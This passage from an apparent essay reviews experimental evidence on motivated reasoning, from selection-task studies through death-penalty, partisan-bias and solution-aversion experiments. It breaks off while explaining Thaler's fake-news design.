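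The experimenter then described a supposed study of monks and rabbis. Some students had to test whether everyone in the study with low emotional lability had died early, and others tested the same claim about high emotional lability. Students had to choose two of four cards, labeled "Low Emotional Lability", "High Emotional Lability", "Early Death" and "Late Death". Those testing the claim about low lability needed "Low Emotional Lability" and "Late Death", because only those cards could reveal someone with low lability who had died late.

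Of the 24 students whose own type was supposed to die early, 11 (46%) chose the right cards, compared with 2 of the 20 (10%) whose type was safe. Whether students were low or high made no significant difference by itself, and neither did which rule they were given; they did better only when the rule linked their own type to early death.

Limiting the choice to two cards made the task easier. A student choosing at random from the six possible pairs would be right 17% of the time, and one who picked the p card and guessed the other would be right 33% of the time. Some of the 46% who chose correctly may therefore have been guessing.

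In the second experiment, 80 students could choose as many cards as they liked. They sat in pairs or threes, and each thought of a well-known stereotype about a group they belonged to. The experimenter picked one student's answer and turned it into a rule for everybody in the session, such as "All Irish are alcoholics" or "All Asian Americans are smart". The cards described four people: a member of the group, a non-member, someone with the trait and someone without it. These are the numbers who chose correctly:

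| | Stereotype of the student's own group | Stereotype of another group |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative** | 16 of 31 (52%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| **Positive** | 2 of 14 (14%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

Students testing a negative stereotype of their own group solved the task 52% of the time, compared with 16% for everyone else. In both experiments nearly everyone chose the p card, so the difference came from whether they also chose the not-q card.

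People know more about their own group, which might have helped them think of exceptions. But if familiarity were the cause, they should also have done better with positive stereotypes of their own group, and they didn't. This check is fairly weak because only 24 students tested positive stereotypes.

Both differences are statistically significant, but their size is uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 12 to 60 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 to 56 in the second. The second interval is probably too narrow because it treats students who sat together and tested the same rule as independent.

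The problem with George's cars also partly applies to this design. "Late Death" was both the not-q card and the most reassuring card, so threatened students may have wanted reassurance and picked the right card without looking for an exception. A general liking for pleasant cards can't explain the results, though, since the safe students saw the same card and mostly ignored it.

### Good checking, unequally applied

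Here the students with a motive to reject the rule made fewer mistakes than the others, even though psychologists usually describe motivated reasoning as a source of mistakes. These students looked where the rule might fail, while most of the others didn't and so could easily have failed to notice if the rule had been false.

Students did not do noticeably worse with rules they liked than with rules they had no stake in. They solved the task 14% of the time with flattering rules about their own group, and 16% or 20% of the time with rules about other groups. The experiment detected a benefit from disliking a rule, but it couldn't have detected much harm from liking one, because success rates were already so low that they had little room to fall.

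That benefit can still leave someone with a biased set of beliefs. Suppose a student hears 100 false rules she would hate to be true and 100 she would love to be true. She believes each rule unless she finds an exception, which she does only when she picks the right cards. At the success rates in the second experiment, she would reject 52 of the rules she hates and 14 of the rules she loves. Every rejection would be correct, but she would still believe 86 pleasant falsehoods and only 48 unpleasant ones. Checking the unpleasant rules less carefully would make her more even-handed, but she would also believe more falsehoods, so she would do better to check the pleasant rules as carefully as the unpleasant ones.

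Dawson and colleagues think their threatened students were moved by something like "this can't be right". They don't claim that the students had become better at logic, and think they might do no better afterwards on a version of the task with letters and numbers. In other studies by the same researchers, people who wanted to reject a claim still usually accepted it after checking it carefully if the evidence was strong.

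It is not clear how far this carries over to judging arguments. In the selection task, finding the evidence is almost the whole problem, because what is on the other side of a card is not open to interpretation. A student who turns over "Late Death" and finds a monk with high lability can't pretend to have found one with low lability. Someone who searches an argument for flaws has more freedom, and may find a real flaw but may also treat a minor gap as fatal. People also examine unwelcome medical results for longer, but the extra attention doesn't guarantee fair judgment in either case.

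### Were the other students making a mistake?

Calling the threatened students better reasoners assumes that p and not-q is the best choice. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, argued that the usual choice of p and q is often a sensible way to gather information. Their example is the claim that eating tripe makes people sick. You could question someone who has eaten tripe, someone who hasn't, someone who feels sick or someone who feels well. The person who feels well is the not-q case, but most people feel well and haven't eaten tripe, so questioning that person will usually teach you very little.

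Oaksford and Chater compare two hypotheses: that everyone who eats tripe feels sick, and that tripe has nothing to do with sickness. They measure uncertainty between the hypotheses in bits:

*uncertainty = −Σ P(H) × log₂ P(H)*

The sum runs over the hypotheses, and P(H) is the probability of each. The result is 1 bit when the two hypotheses are equally probable and 0 when one is certain. The value of a card is its expected information gain, which is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after turning the card over.

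Suppose that 5% of people eat tripe, that 10% of those who don't eat it feel sick anyway, and that the two hypotheses start out equally probable. The four people then have these values:

| Person questioned | Card | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | p | 0.76 |
| Feels sick | q | 0.11 |
| Feels well | not-q | 0.03 |
| Has not eaten tripe | not-p | 0 |

If tripe always makes people sick, about 34% of sick people will have eaten it, compared with only 5% if tripe is harmless. Learning that a sick person ate tripe therefore favours the rule by a likelihood ratio of about 7. Learning that a well person ate tripe would refute the rule, but the chance of getting that answer is only 2.5%.

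This works because tripe eating and sickness are both rare. Oaksford and Chater assume that most things people make rules about are also rare, and that people expect this in the laboratory too. If half of all people ate tripe, checking the sick person would yield 0.16 bits of information and checking the well person 0.31, so the not-q card would be the better choice.

The predicted order matches what people do. In 34 abstract tasks with 845 people, 89% chose the p card, 62% chose q, 25% chose not-q and 16% chose not-p. The value of not-p in the model is zero, so the model doesn't explain why anyone chooses it. Oaksford and Chater added a small constant to the value of every card to allow for such choices.

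Donald Laming argued that the model's psychological assumptions were unjustified and that a correct calculation would agree with logic. Jonathan Evans and David Over argued that the model was wrong about what people ought to do and couldn't explain some existing results. In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater replied that an equivalent measure met the objection about what people ought to do, and that a modified model could explain the results. Ragni and colleagues object that the theory predicts which pairs of cards people tend to choose together, but not how often they make each complete selection. They allow that it may be right for experiments that involve probabilities.

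The instructions are also a difficulty for Oaksford and Chater's explanation, because the rule in the standard task is only about the four cards on the table. A vowel behind the 4 might be evidence for a rule about a large pack, but it can't show what is behind the 7. So Oaksford and Chater may have explained why people make the usual choice without showing that it answers the experimenter's question.

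Oaksford and Chater's argument doesn't justify the choices of the students who felt safe in the early-death experiment. "Early" meant before the median age of death for men, so early deaths were not rare. If half the monks and rabbis died early and half had low emotional lability, then by Oaksford and Chater's measure "Late Death" was worth 0.31 bits and "Early Death" only 0.05. The threatened students therefore chose better by this measure as well as by logic. The stereotype results are less clear, because a rule about Irish alcoholics concerns two fairly small groups and a rule about women drivers does not.

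### Disliking a rule and doubting it

A woman who dislikes the rule "All women are bad drivers" probably also thinks it is false, and she may see herself as an exception, so her success on the task could come from doubt as much as from dislike. In Oaksford and Chater's model, doubting a rule has almost no effect on which cards are best to turn over. But Evans and Over, and separately Klauer, proposed models in which people who doubt a rule are more likely to look for counterexamples.

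Oaksford, Chater and Grainger tested this in *Probabilistic Effects in Data Selection* (1999), first with 128 people and then with another 80. The rule's believability had no detectable effect on which cards people chose. That makes dislike the more likely explanation for the stereotype results. However, Dawson and colleagues cite contrary experiments by Paul Pollard and Evans, in which people chose better when they knew or strongly suspected that a rule was false.

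They also describe an experiment by Klaus Fiedler and Guido Hertel that used the rule that anyone who takes a certain drug becomes immune to AIDS. About 35% of people chose correctly when they read that the manufacturer might be disreputable and were told to try to falsify the rule. Hardly anyone would want such a drug to fail, so dislike probably doesn't explain the result, although the instructions must have helped. The early-death experiment is less open to this problem than the one on stereotypes. Students probably had no opinion about emotional lability and lifespan beforehand, though some may have doubted that they would die young.

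Thibodeau, Peebles and colleagues (2015), in *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along*, used the 2012 US presidential election to compare what people wanted with what they knew. They asked some people just before the election and others just after it to test claims like those of television pundits, such as "The incumbent always wins in a year when unemployment drops". Before the election, liberals were especially good at looking for counterexamples when a claim implied that Mitt Romney would win. Thibodeau and colleagues call this only partial evidence of motivated reasoning, and liberals may also have thought a Romney victory was unlikely.

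Once Barack Obama had won, people looked for counterexamples to claims that had pointed to the wrong winner, whatever their own politics. But the result was a poor guide to which claims still needed checking. A single election can't prove that incumbents always win in certain years, though it can refute that claim, so the claims that had pointed to Obama needed testing as much as before.

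## Do people find more flaws in arguments whose conclusions they oppose?

People give lower ratings to arguments and evidence whose conclusions they oppose. Psychologists have found this with reports about the death penalty, short arguments about abortion and syllogisms about politics. It is harder to show that the reader's position causes the low rating, because the arguments they oppose may be worse. For example, someone who rates every argument for astrology as weak could be judging them all fairly.

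Researchers have two main ways to avoid this problem. They can give the same argument to people on both sides of an issue, so that a difference between the groups can't come from the argument. Or they can write two arguments that are as alike as possible except for their conclusions.

### Two reports about the death penalty

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm and consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One design followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which design went with which result,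 so neither side always had the better one.

Students first read a short summary of a study's result, then a description of its method, critics' comments and the authors' replies. They then rated how well the authors had done the study and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, repeated the experiment online in 2014 with 50 supporters and 68 opponents of capital punishment. These are the average ratings from both experiments:

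| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How well done:** study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| **How well done:** study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| **How convincing:** study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| **How convincing:** study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

In 1979, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher for quality than the other study, and opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. In 2014, the differences were 3.2 and 2.8 points. Psychologists call this pattern biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence for their own view at face value and examine evidence against it critically.

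Supporters and opponents disagreed mainly about the study that found deterrence. In 1979, their ratings of how well done it was differed by 3.6 points, compared with 1.3 points for the other study. In 2014, the gaps were 4.6 and 1.5. Nothing in the design explains this pattern, which is a reason not to assume that people on opposite sides of an issue must be equally biased about every piece of evidence.

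The students' reports of how their views had changed suggest that people on both sides gave some weight to an unwelcome result until they had details to object to. In 1979, after reading only the summary of the study that found deterrence, opponents said their belief in deterrence had gone up by 0.7 points. After reading the methods, the criticisms and the replies, they said it had gone down by 1.0. Supporters' reports on the other study went from −0.9 after the summary to +0.7 after the details. The same reversals appeared in 2014, though the one among supporters was very small (from −0.3 to +0.1).

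### Did reading both studies push people further apart?

Lord and colleagues also concluded that the same mixed evidence had made both sides more extreme, an effect called attitude polarization. This conclusion became at least as famous as their first. After reading both studies, supporters of capital punishment said they had become more favourable to it, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become less favourable, by 1.7.

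Later work has cast much more doubt on polarization than on the unequal ratings. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, along with polarization in the changes that people reported. But people asked how much a study has changed their minds may just be saying which side they are on. A more direct method is to ask for their views before and after they read the evidence and compare the answers. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that did so found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people sometimes move from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

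Guess and Coppock's main objection is that the 1979 experiment had no control group. Every student read one study on each side, so none could be compared with students who had read something else. In their own experiment, Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, and people's beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence. Each report against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for their earlier answers, and liberals' by about 0.2. Each report in favour raised liberals' belief by 0.3. Conservatives favoured capital punishment more than liberals did, so they should have been the group most likely to show a backlash against unwelcome evidence.

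They found much the same with gun control and the minimum wage. The only apparent backlash was among people who thought gun control was unimportant, and it was no stronger than chance could produce given the number of comparisons.

These results are compatible with the unequal ratings. Someone can think a study is poor and still become a little less confident in their own view because of it. A low rating therefore doesn't prove that the reader ignored the evidence, and people who dismiss an argument may have changed their minds more than they admit.

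### Time spent and objections listed

Lord and colleagues gave their students a set of criticisms, so their experiment can't show whether people look for flaws on their own. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, tested this with short arguments that came without any criticism. They proposed that people have a disconfirmation bias, meaning that someone who reads an unwelcome argument searches their memory for material against it, while someone who reads a welcome one usually accepts it with little scrutiny. If so, people should spend longer on arguments they oppose and raise more objections to them.

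The researchers first asked 112 students at the University of Michigan about 45 issues. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students rated 14 arguments, one for each side of seven of the issues. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. In one, the premise was that an executed person can never commit another crime, and the conclusion was that the death penalty should stay. The researchers told the students to rate how far the conclusion followed from the premise, and stressed that this was different from whether they agreed with it.

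Edwards and Smith compared people with fairly strong views on each side of seven issues. On five of them (the death penalty, hitting children, hiring minorities, parental consent for abortion, and adoption by gay and lesbian couples), people spent significantly longer reading arguments they opposed and rated them about half as strong as arguments they agreed with. An average argument took about 12 seconds to read. On the other two, the execution of murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, neither ratings nor reading times differed significantly. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these two issues.

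People with moderate views also rated arguments higher the closer their own views were to the argument's side. This was true for all 14 arguments, but most of the correlations were too weak to rule out chance in such small groups.

In the second part of the experiment, students had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind. Two judges who didn't know what each student believed sorted the thoughts into supporting and opposing ones. Students wrote more when they opposed the position presented, and the difference was significant on three issues. On five issues, they also listed significantly more objections than students who agreed with the position.

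A second experiment, with 85 students at Brown University, used only one argument, against the death penalty. Edwards and Smith chose people with similar scores on a test of facts about capital punishment, so that neither side would know more. Those who disagreed with the argument listed 5.2 thoughts on average, including about four objections. Those who agreed listed 3.5, including about one objection. Among those who disagreed, people with strong feelings about the issue listed more objections than people who held equally extreme views more calmly. The instructions asked for a different thought on each line, but the people with strong feelings also repeated themselves more, so some of their extra objections were not new.

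Having heard more arguments for one's own side cannot by itself explain these numbers. People who support the death penalty have probably heard more arguments for it than against it, which would fill their lists with material on their own side. But this would happen equally for both kinds of argument, so the lists would be about equally long, and they were not. Familiarity could still explain part of the extra reading time, since people read familiar things faster, and Edwards and Smith did not measure how familiar each argument was. They also say that their model takes no position on why people defend their beliefs.

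The students wrote their lists on a page that had only the conclusion at the top, without the premise, so they listed reasons against a position, for example that gay couples can care for children as well as anyone else. Such a reason can be good without revealing any flaw in the argument the student had rated earlier. The experiment shows that people who oppose a conclusion think of more to say against it, which isn't quite the same as finding more mistakes in the reasoning.

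Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two similar but larger experiments, with 126 and 136 participants, on affirmative action and gun control. They asked people to rate arguments on both sides, timed their reading, and had them write down their thoughts about some of the arguments. People rated arguments on their own side as stronger and mostly accepted them, but argued against opposing ones. They also spent longer on opposing arguments, though only by seconds. These results confirm Edwards and Smith's main findings on other issues. They also come closer to showing that people look for faults, because participants wrote down thoughts about arguments rather than about conclusions alone.

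Taber and Lodge also reported polarization, mainly among people with the strongest views and the most political knowledge. They measured it by comparing people's views before and after they saw the arguments. Their result conflicts with Guess and Coppock's findings. However, Taber and Lodge gave everyone arguments on both sides, so the objection about a missing control group applies to their result too.

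### Rejecting one's own argument

In all these experiments, the arguments people opposed and those they welcomed differed at least in content. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) removed even this difference in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by having people judge an argument they had written themselves a few minutes before.

Trouche and colleagues recruited 237 Americans online and gave them five logic problems unrelated to politics. For each problem, people picked one of five answers and explained their choice. They then saw all the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from someone else, and could change their own answer. On one of the five problems, the researchers swapped the answers. They told people they had given an answer that they hadn't, and presented their real answer and explanation as another participant's.

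When asked at the end, 53% said they had noticed the swap. Of the 108 others whom Trouche and colleagues analysed, 60 (56%) rejected their own argument and stuck with an answer they had never chosen. They were more likely to reject their argument when it had supported a wrong answer (66%) than when it had supported the right one (41%), so more of them had the right answer at the end (62%) than at the beginning (41%). In a second experiment with 174 people, the rejection rate was nearly the same (58%).

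As in the selection task, people checked arguments better when they had a reason to resist the conclusion. The drawback was that 41% of those who had been right rejected their own correct reasoning.

People in the experiment believed both that the argument came from someone else and that it contradicted their own answer, and either belief could have made them stricter. The group that didn't notice the swap also probably contained more people who were unsure of their reasoning to begin with, since 64% of those who had solved the problem correctly noticed it, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. People might hold on more firmly to a moral or political argument they cared about, or recognise it sooner.

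### Do people spot real errors more often on the other side?

Researchers can use syllogisms to test whether people actually catch more errors in arguments against their political views, because each syllogism is either valid or invalid. Ratings of everyday arguments have no correct answer to compare them with.

In three studies, Gampa and colleagues gave liberals and conservatives syllogisms with political conclusions and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. Each group was better at spotting invalid arguments for the other side's conclusions, but also wrongly rejected more of the valid ones.

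Dustin Calvillo, Alexander Swan and Abraham Rutchick (2020), in *Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms*, found a similar pattern in two experiments. Conservatives accepted more conservative than liberal conclusions and liberals did the opposite, though both groups were still sensitive to validity. Overall, participants tended to accept liberal conclusions more readily. Julia Aspernäs, Arvid Erlandsson and Artur Nilsson (2023), in *Motivated formal reasoning*, tested a representative sample of 1,005 Swedes. Political orientation predicted which political syllogisms people judged correctly, but not how well they did on syllogisms without political content. The effect is therefore not limited to American students or parties.

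People who oppose a conclusion may only be setting a stricter threshold for calling the argument valid, as in the earlier work on syllogisms, so these results don't show that opposition makes people better at logic. There is some evidence of this threshold effect with social topics too. In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby (2016) had people judge one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence and analysed the answers with signal detection theory. In their first experiment, people's beliefs predicted how readily they called an argument sound, but not how well they told good arguments from bad ones.

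Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, tested whether ideology affects who notices a straw man, the fallacy of misrepresenting a view to make it easier to refute. They wrote 30 short exchanges between two speakers. In 20 of them, the second speaker distorted what the first had said. In one exchange, the first speaker wants to do more for refugees, and the second answers that we can't let "anyone and everyone" in without checks. Half of the straw men came from the left and half from the right.

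The 20 participants were all left-wing and keen on politics. They first answered quick questions about what the speakers had said, and their answers showed no reliable effect of ideology. They then rated every argument from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore their own views. On average, they rated left-wing replies 3.7 points higher than right-wing replies, and replies with a straw man 0.85 points lower than replies without one. Finally, an interviewer asked them to explain each rating. When a reply contained a straw man, they mentioned the distortion less than half the time, and the data don't show that they did so more often when the reply came from the right.

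This experiment is too small to establish that people dislike the other side's arguments without being any more likely to notice the flaws in them. The 95% interval for the odds ratio of noticing runs from about 0.2 to nearly 2, so the experiment could easily have missed a large difference in one direction or a moderate one in the other. The interviewer also never asked directly about misrepresentation, so people may have noticed some straw men and not mentioned them.

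The ratings are just as hard to interpret. The left-wing and right-wing arguments dealt with different points in different words, some of them rude, and Seremeta and colleagues had no right-wing participants to rate the same arguments. The study therefore lacked both safeguards described at the start. Some of the 3.7 points could come from the left-wing arguments being better written.

PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports on more recent experiments that directly compared the influence of belief and argument quality. Whether an argument matched people's beliefs affected their ratings roughly three times as much as whether it was good or bad. The researchers suspected that asking people for their opinions first might have suggested that opinions were supposed to count, so in a second experiment half the participants rated the arguments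 before giving their opinions. This made no apparent difference. A third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and used two kinds of bad argument. People rated good arguments highest, followed by arguments with conflicting evidence and then appeals to authority.

The three-to-one figure depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments and how strongly people felt about the topics. If the bad arguments had been gibberish, quality would presumably have influenced people more than side did. The experiments do show that people can tell better arguments from worse ones and still be influenced more by which side an argument is on.

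### Are liberals and conservatives equally biased?

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Peter Ditto and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 51 experiments involving more than 18,000 participants. They defined partisan bias as judging otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports one's political beliefs or allegiances than when it challenges them. In a typical experiment of this kind, researchers give everyone the same study and vary only which side its result favours.

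The average effect was a correlation of 0.245. For two groups of equal size, this is a difference in ratings of about half a standard deviation, which is moderate by the usual conventions in psychology. The correlation was 0.235 among liberals and 0.255 among conservatives, and Ditto and colleagues concluded from this small difference that the two sides were about equally biased.

Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed this in *False Equivalence* (2019). They argued that the experiments were a poor sample for comparing left and right, because researchers had picked issues and materials for other purposes and in ways that tended to hide differences between the sides. They cited other research which, in their view, shows that liberals reason more carefully on the whole. They also objected to the word "bias". They argued that people with different beliefs can reasonably judge the same evidence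 differently, so calling a judgment biased makes no sense without a standard of accuracy or consistency.

In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues replied that the experiments covered many of the central issues in American politics. They said a fair comparison has to give both sides a similar motive and opportunity to be biased. They had also chosen the studies hardest to explain as reasonable updating on prior beliefs, and said most scientists and laypeople would regard the behaviour in those studies as bias.

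On the first point, the two groups are partly answering different questions. If researchers choose materials that provoke both sides equally, they can learn how people react to a similar provocation, but not which side meets such provocations more often or is more often wrong. The meta-analysis is good evidence that both liberals and conservatives show the effect, but weaker evidence that they are equally prone to it in ordinary life.

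On the second point, appealing to what most people would call bias doesn't settle much, because most people may be wrong about when it is reasonable to discount evidence. Selecting the studies carefully is a better answer, but how good depends on each study's design. The 1979 ratings, for example, are open to the objection, because supporters and opponents of the death penalty started with different beliefs about deterrence as well as different wishes.

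### What the ratings measure

Across these experiments, people give higher ratings to arguments whose conclusions they accept, whether they are judging the same argument or arguments that researchers have matched as closely as they can. An exact replication found biased assimilation again after 35 years, and more than one laboratory has found that people spend longer reading arguments whose conclusions they oppose and raise more objections to them. The evidence is much weaker for the polarization that Lord and colleagues inferred from students' own reports of how their views had changed.

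Outside the logic problems, unequal ratings don't show which side is wrong. Supporters rated the study finding deterrence at 1.5 and opponents rated it at −2.1, but either rating, or neither, could have been close to what the study deserved. The ratings also don't show why the two sides differed. One opponent might have rated the study at −2 because they didn't want the death penalty to work, and another because they had read several real studies that found no deterrence. Both ratings would have counted as evidence of the same bias.

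## Is the cause dislike of the conclusion or disbelief in it?

People's wishes probably affect how they judge an argument independently of their beliefs, at least when the conclusion bears on their politics or on something personal such as their health. Most experiments on issues like the death penalty can't separate dislike from disbelief, since the two usually go together. The best evidence comes from a few experiments in which researchers changed what people wanted to be true, or asked them a question to which their earlier beliefs were irrelevant.

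### How disbelief alone can produce harsh ratings

Imagine two readers who have no feelings about capital punishment and only want to know whether it deters murder. One is 80% confident that it does, and the other is 80% confident that it doesn't. They agree that half the studies on this question are well done, that a well-done study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that a badly done one gets it 50% of the time. Both then hear that a new study found that capital punishment does deter murder.

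The first reader expects a well-done study to find deterrence 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a badly done one to find it 50% of the time. The chance that this study was well done is therefore 74/(74 + 50), or about 60%. For the second reader, a well-done study would find deterrence only 26% of the time, so the chance is 26/(26 + 50), or about 34%. If a psychologist asked them to rate the study, their ratings would differ in the same direction as those of the students at Stanford, although neither reader wants any particular answer. (Whether people ought to use their priors in this way is a separate question.)

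James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this point about climate change research in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), arguing that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning would look the same if people were trying to be accurate but disagreed about which evidence was credible. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller review the wider field in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (2025) and call this the observational equivalence problem. They think wishes and prior beliefs probably both contribute to most biased judgments, so researchers still have to find out how much each contributes.

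### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

Psychologists had much the same dispute in the 1970s about why people take credit for their successes and blame their failures on circumstances. Critics pointed out that people who expect to succeed will find it more plausible that a success was their own doing, whether or not they want to believe it. Some theorists concluded that no experiment of this kind could settle the dispute.

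To try to move the dispute forward, Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, asked how a wish could affect reasoning. She distinguished two goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they think most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods they think most likely to produce it. Kunda counted both as motivated reasoning, though most psychologists now use the term only for the second. A person can also have both goals at once. For example, a patient waiting for a test result may badly want both to know the truth and to get good news.

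Kunda found considerable evidence that accuracy goals change how people think. In several experiments, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions. They also wrote more complex descriptions of another person and predicted that person's answers to a personality test more accurately. The expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the information, which suggests that the goal affected how they took the information in. But wanting to be right doesn't help people who are mistaken about how to reach the right answer. In one experiment, people who expected to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant details than other people did.

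In Kunda's account of directional goals, people search their memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want, without noticing that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different answer. Someone who hopes to do well at university may remember more past successes than failures, and may invent a theory about why their personality suits academic work. But people also want a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't build one, they don't draw the conclusion. Kunda thought people often have to accept conclusions they dislike, for instance when the arguments are strong.

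If Kunda is right, dislike and disbelief are harder to separate than they first appear. The hopeful student who has remembered mostly successes now sincerely believes that success is likely. A psychologist who asked about the student's expectations would record this belief as a prior, though the student holds it partly because of a wish. Beliefs can also shape wishes, as when people come to want a policy because they believe it works.

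### Why random assignment often doesn't help

Experiments that randomly vary a study's result, like those in the meta-analysis of partisan bias, ensure that people judge the same methods. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, 2020) argue that such designs often still fail to show that political motives caused the difference in ratings. Changing the result changes both whether a reader likes it and whether it fits what the reader already believes. Researchers also cannot randomly assign people to be liberals or conservatives, who differ in their beliefs as well as their loyalties.

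Dan Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* presents a careful version of the design, meant to distinguish politically motivated reasoning from a Bayesian search for the truth. But a difference in how much weight two groups give the same evidence doesn't prove a motive. The two readers above weighed the same study differently, and they had no motive beyond curiosity.

Tappin and colleagues leave open the possibility that motives have an effect. They looked for one in their 2021 paper, *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, by asking people for their beliefs before showing them the evidence, then comparing people who had similar beliefs but different loyalties. In three studies, political identity still predicted how people judged the evidence after the researchers had allowed for prior beliefs.

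Hutmacher and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024), who measured wishes more directly. People said whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, and then rated the methods of a made-up study. Some knew the study's result and some didn't. The ratings from those who didn't are a useful baseline, because liking or disliking the result couldn't have affected them. Both beliefs and wishes affected the ratings.

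These results make it less likely that disbelief explains everything, but the statistical adjustment for belief depends on how well the questions measure it. "Do you think this policy is effective?" measures belief only roughly, because two people can give the same answer when one is much surer than the other. The surer one is probably also the keener supporter, so part of the apparent effect of supporting a policy could be an effect of belief that the question didn't measure.

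### Giving people a new reason to want something

A researcher can avoid this problem by creating the wish and deciding at random who gets it. The selection-task experiment on early death did this by varying which students a rule threatened. Peter Ditto and David Lopez used a medical test in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* (1992). They said they were testing people for a dangerous enzyme deficiency and asked them to put saliva on a strip. Some people heard that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

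When the unchanged strip meant bad news, people waited longer before accepting that the test had finished. About half of them rechecked the result, for example by dipping the strip again, compared with fewer than one in five of the others. In a further experiment, people who got bad news rated the test as less accurate and mentioned more unusual things in their recent lives that could have affected the result.

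In the experiment, bad news made people more careful, but it was also more surprising, because most people assume they don't have a dangerous deficiency. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance they have one should be more suspicious of a positive result than of a negative one, even if they don't care which they get. Random assignment made the two groups' prior beliefs similar, but the bad result still fitted those beliefs less well than the good one. So the experiment is good evidence that people apply different standards to good and bad news, but weaker evidence that they do so because they want the good news.

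Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, came closer by keeping the claim the same and changing what people thought would follow from it. They suspected that many people who deny a problem are objecting to the remedy usually proposed for it. In one experiment, which Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) summarises, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a proposed remedy. For some, the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions. For others, it relied on the free market and new technology.

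Among Republicans, 22% said they believed temperatures would rise by at least that much when the remedy was regulation, and 55% did when it was the free market. Democrats' answers didn't depend on the remedy. In another experiment, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. The effect therefore isn't limited to conservatives or to the climate.

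Both groups of Republicans read the same forecast and presumably started with the same average beliefs about the climate, so a difference in priors can't easily explain a gap of 33 percentage points. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the three experiments had only between 120 and 188 participants each. Even if the climate experiment was the largest and half its participants were Republicans, a 95% interval for the gap would run from roughly 15 to 50 points.

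Two explanations of the gap remain that don't involve Republicans believing what they wanted to. They may have guessed that a forecast accompanied by a carbon tax came from campaigners, and so trusted it less. Or they may have used the question about temperature to express opposition to the tax, without changing their beliefs about the climate. Also, the experiment measured agreement with a claim, so it doesn't show that people would have found more flaws in an argument for it.

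Campbell and Kay's idea is useful even if the effect turns out to be smaller. Hardly anyone in either party wants the planet to warm, so dislike of warming alone can't explain why the parties disagree about it. The parties differ in how much they dislike what they expect to have to do about it. To work out why a reader resists an argument, we may therefore need to ask what the reader thinks will happen if everybody accepts it.

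### A question to which prior beliefs are irrelevant

In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler asked people a question that they should all answer the same way whatever they believed, rather than trying to give them the same beliefs.

Thaler first had about a thousand Americans estimate figures on political subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change. Each guess had to be one they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying either that the true figure was above their guess or that it was below. The message was equally likely to come from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. People didn't know which source they had, and Thaler asked them how likely it was to be the honest one.

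There are four possible cases, and they are equally probable:

| | True figure is above the guess | True figure is below the guess |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest source** | Message is "above" (25%) | Message is "below" (25%) |
| **Lying source** | Message is "below" (25%) | Message is "above" (25%) |

Whether the message is "above" or "below", the source is honest in one of the two possible cases and lying in the other. So the message contains no information about the source, and people who follow the rules of probability should say 50%. Their views about crime don't matter, because the guess already reflects those views.

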